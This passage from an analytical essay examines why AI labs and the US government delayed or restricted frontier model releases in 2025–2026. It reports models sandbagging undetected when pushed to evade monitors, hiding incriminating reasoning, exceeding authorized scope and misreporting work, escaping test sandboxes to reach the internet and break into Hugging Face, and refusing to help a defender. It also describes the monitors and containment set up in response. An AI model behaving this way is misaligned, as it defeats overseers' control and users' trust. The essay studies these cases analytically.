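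If rank explained the split at OpenAI, it should have produced one at Anthropic too. Sixteen people are fewer than 1 percent of OpenAI's staff, which numbered 1,700 even in late 2024, and employees who care enough to donate are not typical. Still, the filings show that some staff are willing to oppose their own president publicly, under their own names. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that they can do so because their talent is hard to replace.

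### Why resigning may use up a researcher's power

Few people know how to build a frontier model, and training new experts takes years. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people once knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. Leading researchers could earn $5 million or more a year. A lab that loses them may also strengthen a rival, so their wishes influence its decisions even if they have no vote. The staff revolt of November 2023 succeeded for much the same reason.

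The essay concedes that probably no single employee can stop a release. Executives control the training budget, and when someone resigns, others take their place. A threat to leave therefore works best when several people make it together and have not yet carried it out.

Suppose that delaying a launch by a month would cost a lab $10 million. One researcher, whose departure would cost it $30 million, has a 20 percent chance of resigning if the launch goes ahead. The lab's expected loss from launching is $6 million, so it launches. If there are two such researchers, the expected loss is $12 million, so it waits. But if both already resigned over the previous launch, the lab no longer risks losing them and has no reason to wait. The numbers are invented, and real executives do not calculate so neatly, but whatever the amounts, researchers lose this influence once they resign.

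Scarcity also protects some people more than others. When a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, the next model may take longer to build. When a safety researcher leaves, the lab loses expertise it may badly need, but an executive impatient to launch also loses an opponent. The drawback of Bengio's advice is that if everyone who puts safety first followed it, the labs would lose talent, and the people left to argue about the next release would be those who worried least.

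Someone who resigns also loses access to the most advanced models and, as Lawfare pointed out after the 2024 departures, a good position from which to warn about a dangerous one. The sacrifice can make a warning more believable, and Coxon's lost equity probably helped his. Resigning may also persuade legislators or the public, who have powers that a researcher lacks. But it works only once, and the person's later warnings will rest on increasingly old knowledge.

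Safety researchers who stay at a company also face limits. Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three employees, reportedly safety researchers, for mishandling sensitive information. Achiam, by then a former employee, accepted that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but he argued that the kind of information these three had handled mattered a great deal. OpenAI has not said what kind it was. Colleagues who do not know what they are allowed to disclose may keep quiet about things they could have discussed.

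Researchers may also become easier to replace. If AI agents take over more of the work that only a few people could once do, a lab will have less to lose when one of those people threatens to leave.

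## Why have labs sometimes held a model back?

OpenAI lost several of its safety leaders in the summer of 2026, yet in August it slowed one model over safety concerns, and in September it cancelled the release of another. Such restraint is a harder test of the three explanations than a careless release. If labs released 95 of every 100 models on schedule, someone who always predicted a release would be right 95 times without understanding anything about labs. An explanation in which habits lead only to carelessness, or the product team always wins internal disputes, would fail on the same five models.

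All three explanations allow for restraint, so choosing between them depends on the details of each case. But outsiders mostly learn about restraint when a company announces it, and calling a model too powerful to release is also good advertising. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it lost little by waiting nine months. Labs in the more recent cases had more to lose, because they had paying customers and close competitors.

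### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, with stricter safeguards than it had ever used, though it had not settled whether its Responsible Scaling Policy required them. It did so because of the results of tests on biological weapons. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring such a weapon, and those who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could not tell whether the model had crossed the policy's danger threshold, though it had ruled this out for every earlier model.

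Anthropic therefore applied AI Safety Level 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Separate programs checked questions and answers for a narrow range of weapons topics, and more than 100 security measures protected the model's weights from theft. Under the policy, the decision belonged to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Treating "we cannot rule it out" as a reason to act puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is safe. At NASA before the Challenger launch, the burden fell instead on the engineers who wanted to stop. Suppose tests leave a 30 percent chance that a model is over the threshold. A lab that requires safeguards only when danger is more likely than not would require none, while a lab that waives them only when the chance is below 5 percent would require all of them. The labs would act differently because of rules written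 years earlier, even if their test results were identical and their staff equally honest.

Routines explain this case well. No public accident had forced Anthropic to act. On the same day, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the new safeguards, which suggests that it was applying a rule to each model rather than acting out of general caution. The next version, Opus 4.1, came out in August with the same protections. But Anthropic could also change the rule. Eight days before the launch, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

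The safeguards required engineering time and computing power and wrongly blocked some questions, but they are not known to have delayed the launch. The case therefore shows that a written rule can lead a lab to add protections, which is easier than delaying a release.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of a sharp increase in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organizations, which used it to secure their software in a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's written rules do less to explain this decision, because the 2025 version of its policy listed hacking as a subject to investigate but set no threshold that required particular safeguards.

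Anthropic had also loosened the policy in February 2026 by withdrawing its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outran its control of them. The policy's new reasoning, quoted by Axios, was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Anthropic nevertheless restricted its best model two months later.

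The danger was probably real, although the company had an interest in advertising it. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding flaws.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release. Waiting had delayed general sales by about two months, though the selected organizations had the model in the meantime.

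The caution also created problems for other people. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, but the models refused to help. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that Hugging Face had to use an open-source Chinese model instead.

Prediction 2, that a lab handles a release much like the previous one, fails here, because Anthropic changed the form of the release when it noticed that the model was different in kind. Anthropic had some warning, since it disclosed in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state were using Claude in a spying campaign. But that was five months earlier, and the restriction addressed a new level of ability more than that misuse. The judgment of Anthropic's leaders seems to explain the decision better than any written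 rule does. Outsiders cannot tell whether those leaders agreed from the start or had to bargain.

### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI reasoned about Astra as Anthropic had about Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so it acted as though it might have. OpenAI wrote that it was "applying the same principle" it had followed in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level in biology and it strengthened safeguards, expanded testing and brought in outside experts. The company was deliberately repeating a procedure, and in this case the routine made it more careful.

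On September 1, OpenAI settled on a Critical rating for Astra. In one test on 20 serious software vulnerabilities, the model also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI planned to release the model generally but give only a small group of testers its most advanced hacking features. Forlini reports that this group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure.

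OpenAI released Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after it first announced the slowdown. The restraint had several costs:

- **Research time.** OpenAI wrote in its August statement on pacing that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".
- **Computing power.** Monitoring a model while it worked took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the model.
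- **Sales.** OpenAI regarded defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, Forlini reports, and it was now keeping its best product in that field from most customers.
- **Annoyed users.** OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some that had nothing to do with security, according to Axios.

OpenAI did not delay Astra's release over a second finding, that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported on launch day that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI wrote that it took the trend seriously.

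This contrast supports Prediction 3, that evidence with no place in the procedure does not change the decision. Evidence about hacking, which had a written threshold, slowed the release, while evidence about monitorability, which had no threshold in the Preparedness Framework, went into a report. But OpenAI had a respectable argument for going ahead. The worst results came from tests in which researchers instructed the model to hide, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as they flagged Sol. OpenAI's leaders may have taken the monitorability finding into account and reasonably decided that other evidence mattered more.

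### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI shelved the next version. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on September 28, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

OpenAI held the model back because it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it fell short on staying within its authorized scope and on how it reported its work to users, sometimes giving an inaccurate account of what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model was willing to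 go beyond its original task without checking back for directions. Jain also said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe when used inside the company as well as in users' hands.

OpenAI's newer alignment tests probably led it to stop GPT-6.1. The Critical threshold that had slowed GPT-6 Astra cannot explain the decision, because deception and straying from a task are not among the three dangers that the Preparedness Framework tracks. After the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025, the company had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and with GPT-6 Astra it introduced alignment tests that could block a model's internal use. In the change log of that model's system card, OpenAI (2026) records that it updated some of its alignment evaluations on September 22, six days before the cancellation, and reported GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. Those results would have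 given it a fair baseline for judging GPT-6.1.

A rule that a new model must behave at least as well as the one before it could explain both September decisions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was worse at this than GPT-6 Astra. The company has not published such a rule, so this is an inference from two cases.

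Nobody could apply the rule mechanically, because test scores contain some random error. A new model that is exactly as safe as the old one has an even chance of scoring worse on any one test. With *k* independent tests, the chance that it scores worse on at least one is 1 − 0.5<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 75 percent for two tests and 99.9 percent for ten. A lab that ran ten tests and tolerated no decline would almost never release such a model, so someone has to decide how large a decline matters. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a fairly close judgment. Under OpenAI's rules, that judgment belonged to Sam Altman or a person he designated, although Jain was the one who explained it.

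A lab that compares each model only with its predecessor has to watch for a slow decline. If it accepts a model that is slightly less honest, that model becomes the standard for the next one. NASA's engineers widened the range of acceptable damage to the shuttle's rubber O-rings in much the same way.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Most of what it has described changing in between concerns how it trains and contains its models.

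| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| The week before September 28 | Announced a temporary halt to training its top models on tasks that involve external tools |
| September 28 | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, and published draft guidelines for safety documentation in training |
| October 23 | Described new offline environments for training and testing, and the return to frontier training |
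| November 17 | Published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| November 18 | Published its statement on managing risk from training to deployment |

The October change was the largest. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building an "offline world" in which models train without the internet, then using the company's strongest models to attack that world's boundaries. These agents looked for ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain them), reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. That summer, agents had reached the internet and communicated between such tasks without permission.

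In its November statement, OpenAI set out different protections for three stages. During research, it keeps models in closed environments. Before and during internal deployment, it tests their alignment and watches their behavior closely. For external deployment, it adds protections against large-scale misuse and misalignment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds. In July, by contrast, OpenAI took days to connect its own agents with the break-in.

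OpenAI also acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. A company preparing to sell shares has little reason to exaggerate its delays, so this admission makes the statement better evidence than a list of intentions would be.

Safer training environments may stop a model from learning that breaking rules is rewarded, but they do not make it more honest. Comparing all three Astra models on the same tests of deception and authorized scope would show whether GPT-6.2 corrected the faults that held back GPT-6.1, and whether OpenAI relaxed its standard to release it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", so the release documents at least addressed deception by then.

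### Did new people make the difference?

Prediction 7 links a reversal to a change in people or powers, and OpenAI's people had changed by August. The departures included Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist. Axios also lists the recent departures of Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams.

But these people's jobs favored caution, so if their influence had been holding releases back, OpenAI should have become less careful after they left. Heidecke's successors may have been more persuasive than he was, but nothing in the public record suggests it. Safety, security and research staff can pause work after an alert, but OpenAI introduced that power as part of the slowdown, so it doesn't explain why the slowdown happened.

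The departures may also have mattered because more could follow. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. If he is right, employees influenced the decision through the threat of resignation, which is a form of bargaining even though no one gained a new post or vote.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer test, and it counts against Prediction 7. OpenAI had planned an October launch but reversed that decision when its evaluations came back worse. Altman was chief executive and Jain was already leading safety systems when the company released GPT-6 Astra, so the known difference between September 3 and September 28 was the evidence from the evaluations.

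People's jobs also didn't always predict their positions. Jain's reasons were what one would expect from a head of safety. But OpenAI quotes Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, whose job is to make models more capable, as writing that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution".

### A recent failure or a written rule?

OpenAI staff attributed part of Astra's delay to the Hugging Face break-in. A spokesperson told Forlini that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe. OpenAI therefore had two reasons to wait at the same time, a public embarrassment and a threshold it had written down in advance.

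Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic helps to separate these reasons. In August, both companies were preparing to sell shares, faced the same competitors, and had recently disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing. OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic concluded that it did not need to. Axios called this a "script flip" because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

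OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules differed in the same direction as their decisions. OpenAI's framework still required a halt for a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards, whereas Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause six months earlier. This is decent evidence that routines influenced the decisions. However, OpenAI also had more to repair, because its agents had escaped from their test environment, while Anthropic's had been given internet access by mistake. The comparison therefore cannot fully separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the failures.

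The most plausible account of OpenAI's behavior combines both explanations. The failure led the company to build stricter checks (Prediction 4), and those checks stopped GPT-6.1 Astra two months later without any new disaster on the same scale. Kanchwala notes that, in between, an OpenAI model was found to have accessed a database of Australia's health system, so the company had little time to forget the failure. The two Anthropic cases show that a lab can hold a model back without a recent public failure.

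### What did waiting cost?

Prediction 1 is that a lab delays or restricts a model when release would cost it more than it gains. A public failure also makes a delay or restriction more likely, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose that delaying a launch costs $300 million and that another break-in would cost $3 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. Waiting is worth the money if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 10 percentage points. These figures are invented, but after July any sensible executive would have raised their estimates of both the chance and the cost.

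The evidence is mixed on how much OpenAI sacrificed by delaying Astra. It could expect to lose customers, and Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra launched (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). But the delay lasted only a few weeks, and a second incident shortly before a sale of shares could have been ruinous.

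Rational choice explains the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra rather better. Although OpenAI cancelled the launch the day before its annual developer conference, it still had a new flagship model to sell, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. On the day of the conference, OpenAI added Dots, its new always-on agents, to the documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which powered them. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in October, the cancellation made customers wait 17 to 47 days longer for the version described in November's system card.

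The faults were also bad for business. OpenAI wanted to sell a model that could do complicated work with less supervision, and a customer can't leave an agent unsupervised if it exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. An agent that deceives its user harms the customer first, whereas most of the harm from a model that might help someone build a weapon would fall on people who never bought it. A lab that cared only about revenue might therefore have shelved GPT-6.1 too, so the decision is weaker evidence of concern for the public than it appears.

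Rational choice explains the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 less well, because Anthropic accepted the burden without knowing whether it had to and had no recent scandal to recover from. A rule that required proof of safety is a simpler explanation, and the rule was public beforehand. An analyst could instead say that Anthropic was protecting its reputation for safety, but a goal of that kind can always be supplied afterward.

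The longest of these delays, for Mythos Preview, lasted about two months, and no lab is known to have lost its market position because of one. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first confirms that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. OpenAI is not known to have used this clause for Astra. It would be much more tempted to do so if a delay lasted six months and a competitor were selling a similar model throughout.

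## Do the explanations fit how governments release or restrict models?

In June 2026, the US government twice kept a finished model from the public, by ordering Anthropic to block foreign users of one and asking OpenAI to offer another only to a short list of customers. Earlier that year, it had punished Anthropic for placing too many limits on military use of its models. If one person had made all these decisions, it would be hard to tell whether they wanted AI companies to be more or less careful. Allison developed the routines and bargaining explanations to account for this kind of government behavior, so Predictions 2 to 7 should fit governments at least as well as they fit companies.

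### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Judge Rita Lin lists the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, followed in July 2025 by an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

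In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his staff to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first and that existing law had not foreseen what AI could do with surveillance data. He negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

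Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

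Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote that the government "will not do business with them again!" A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it.

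The Pentagon wrote down its reasons after the order. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated Monday, March 2, one business day later, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### A decision that came before the procedure

This decision does not look like the product of routines, because Hegseth announced it before his staff had taken any of the required steps. The law he cited requires him to consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and explain this to Congress. Pentagon regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment later came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company. He explained that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after reorganizations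 in 2025. Lin found no discussion of less intrusive measures in the record, and she inferred that the Pentagon had produced the paperwork to justify a decision already made.

This counts against Prediction 2, that an organization handles a case much like the previous one, because Hegseth broke with two years of practice. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but instead used a rarely invoked law. The case does not support Prediction 3 either. The Pentagon's procedures allowed for evidence in Anthropic's favor, such as the 18 months of vetting and the tests each new Claude model had to pass before military use. That evidence made no difference because Hegseth had already decided.

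Routines explain much better how the agencies carried out the president's order, and Allison expected them to explain implementation best. Each agency cut off Claude using a method it already had. The General Services Administration, which buys software for much of the government, suspended Claude on a shared platform. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks, the nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to authorize Claude.

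Hegseth chose his penalties from existing laws, but their availability does not explain why he chose them. The most familiar option was to contract with another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. Hegseth instead used a supply chain law that Congress had written in 2010 against saboteurs, mainly foreign ones. He probably passed over the easier option because it would have put little pressure on Anthropic and would not have warned other companies. He also forbade contractors all dealings with the company, which the government's lawyers later conceded no statute allowed him to do.

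The Pentagon had a reasonable argument for treating Anthropic as a risk. An army cannot easily inspect a model, and a supplier with moral objections could train the next version to refuse orders during a war. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the Pentagon tests every replacement, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models. The government's remaining claim was that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted, and Lin found that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism.

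### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts ruled differently on each designation. Lin suspended the first on March 26 and struck it down on August 27, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. The second, made under a 2018 law, went directly to an appeals court in Washington, which upheld it two to one on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

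The appeals ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In September, Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

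The split supports Prediction 6, that the outcome depends more on who holds approval rights than on the evidence, because two courts reviewed the same dispute and ruled differently. But the courts applied different laws, so they were not answering quite the same question, and one changed vote in Washington would have made the rulings agree.

Using two laws also gave Hegseth two chances for a designation to survive in court. If each had an even chance and the rulings were independent, at least one would survive 75 percent of the time. The real advantage was smaller because both cases rested on the same events.

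### Did other agencies still want Anthropic's models?

Agencies with different jobs at first took similar positions on Anthropic, contrary to what Prediction 5 implies. Lin found that eight civilian agencies, including the State Department and the Treasury, issued orders ending their use of Claude, most within hours of the president's post. Five others took interim steps. An internal State Department message told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

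Differences appeared in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided to give only to selected organizations. According to news reports that Lin cites, the White House budget office began setting up rules for agencies to use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Claude only weeks before. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) also reports that the NSA and other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic after Hegseth had acted against the company.

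The NSA is the most telling case because it is part of the Pentagon. It breaks into foreign computer systems and helps defend American ones, and the model's hacking ability was useful for both. Its position therefore reflected its own work rather than the Pentagon's. This supports Prediction 5 fairly well. The agencies were not defying the president, though, because Lin's order of March 26 had suspended his ban and left them free to use Anthropic's products.

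Michael held two of the relevant jobs, assessing risk and negotiating. He wrote in the first role on March 2 that Anthropic had become an "unacceptable national security threat", and two days later, as negotiator, that a deal was close. Lin took the contradiction as a sign that the stated reason was a pretext. It could also show how strongly a task affects what an official writes, which is close to what Schub found about presidents' advisers. Both may be true, since an official can supply a pretext because the job requires one.

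The government's renewed interest counts against Prediction 7, which links a reversal to a change in people or powers. Seven weeks after the president promised never to deal with Anthropic again, senior White House officials were discussing Mythos with Amodei, and nobody important had changed office in between. The injunction was a change in power that an outsider can date, but it only allowed agencies to use Anthropic's models and did not make anyone ask for a new one. Rational choice explains the reversal better, because Anthropic now had something the government badly wanted.

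### An order on testing before release

Because of Mythos, some officials also came to believe that the government should see such models before anyone else. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order meant to give it that early access, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs the order on voluntary testing. |
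| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public. |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic turns both off for everyone. |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected organizations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 for about 20 organizations. |
| June 30 | Commerce ends its restrictions on both Anthropic models. |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public. |

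In late May, the White House abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical draft of the order after it had already invited AI executives to the ceremony (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Officials disagreed about how strict and how compulsory the testing should be, and their infighting delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

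The signed executive order looks like a bargain between government and industry. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer could share it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days may not reflect a compromise, however, if testers had shown that they needed a month. The final version also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the others must consult, according to BGR.

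Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the White House science office, the standards agency NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and others had 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The Air Force had the same kind of power over categories during the missile crisis.

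The order creates no right to block a release. Developers can choose whether to give the government early access, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order authorizes no licensing requirement and sets no criteria for choosing the trusted partners. Whoever draws up the list therefore has a lot of discretion.

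### Why Commerce reached for export rules

Ten days after the order, Commerce restricted two models under a different power. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's new models and access their hacking abilities. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, could use the models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone.

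This is the best American example of officials using a tool because it was available. The export rules let Commerce impose a license requirement on a single company, effective immediately, by sending it a confidential letter. The law firm Mayer Brown concludes that Commerce "activated the tools at its disposal".

Export controls fitted Fable 5 badly, because its users send questions and receive answers but never receive the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this counts as an export. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was generally not an export. Commerce's best counterargument is that a foreign lab could ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, but the rules do not usually treat a possible transfer as an actual one.

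Other tools were no better. The Treasury can restrict some cloud services through sanctions, but the law behind those sanctions protects the free flow of information, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the confidential letter. The closest match was an export rule covering model weights, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration abandoned that May, before it had a use for it. Lutnick, like the quarterback in Allison's analogy, could choose only from existing routines.

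However, the episode does not fit Prediction 3 well. A company warned senior officials directly, outside any testing procedure, and the warning changed what the government did within days of the model's release. The unease of OpenAI's testers about GPT-4o had much less effect. An informal warning may have more effect when the person who hears it can act alone.

Lutnick also reversed himself quickly. On June 26, he exempted certain trusted partners of Anthropic, and the government let the company offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that Commerce ended the controls on June 30. The restrictions had lasted 18 days, and neither the secretary nor the president had changed, so Prediction 7 does not explain this reversal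 either. New safeguards may have satisfied Commerce, or the department may have worried about a lawsuit that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had filed on June 23.

### Who limited the release of GPT-5.6?

OpenAI was preparing its own launch during these weeks. On June 24, Sam Altman told employees that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model Over Security Concerns* first reported this the next day. A source told Axios that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick also talked to Altman about the model on June 24 and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

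The participants described the arrangement differently:

- Altman wrote to his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".
- OpenAI told the public, in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.
- A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

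Altman's memo is probably the best guide to what happened in practice, though he had some reason to blame the government for a delay that his staff disliked. The official was right about the law, since the executive order did not authorize mandatory approval and its voluntary framework did not exist yet, as Fortune (2026) noted at the time. Even so, for almost two weeks the government decided who could use GPT-5.6.

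If Prediction 6 refers only to formal approval rights, it therefore fails here, as it did when OpenAI's directors lost to employees who had no vote. OpenAI may have complied because it had just seen what Commerce could do to a competitor. But that threat cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was already working with the administration on this release before the letter to Anthropic.

The dates allow a rough check on whether complying was worthwhile. The preview delayed the general launch by 13 days, while the letter to Anthropic had been in force for 18. If OpenAI cared only about lost days of sales, it should have complied only if it saw more than a 72 percent chance (13/18) of receiving a similar letter otherwise. But losing a product that customers already depend on is worse than launching it late. If a day of withdrawal was twice as bad as a day of delay, a 36 percent chance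 would have been enough, and a cautious executive could well have believed in June 2026 that the risk was that high.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, ran the tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer the center's questions, and a source told Axios that the wider launch followed this additional testing. CAISI could inform the decision but is not known to have made it. It already had voluntary agreements to test major developers' models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The White House used an existing testing program to address a new worry, which supports Prediction 2.

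The form of the release also had a precedent. By late June, the government wanted other models of similar ability released the way Anthropic had released Mythos Preview. "This is what's happening with models of that caliber," the source told Axios. Anthropic had chosen this approach once, and it was becoming the government's usual practice. OpenAI's own rules did not require this kind of release for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, because the company had found that the model was below its Critical threshold for hacking.

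The review also shows how a government can overlook what its procedure leaves out. Officials focused on which customers could use GPT-5.6. The attack on Hugging Face, in which Sol took part, peaked two days after the public launch. It came from OpenAI's internal tests, so no list of approved customers could have prevented it. This matches Prediction 3 on a larger scale, since the review covered release but not internal use.

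### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but cannot block their release. When the government set it up in 2023, no British law required developers to submit a model before release. Ministers built a new organization instead of relying on existing ones, and hired researchers who could have worked at the labs, but they gave it no new legal power. The institute therefore still depends on developers' cooperation to test models, as its late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro showed, and its influence depends on whether they want its advice.

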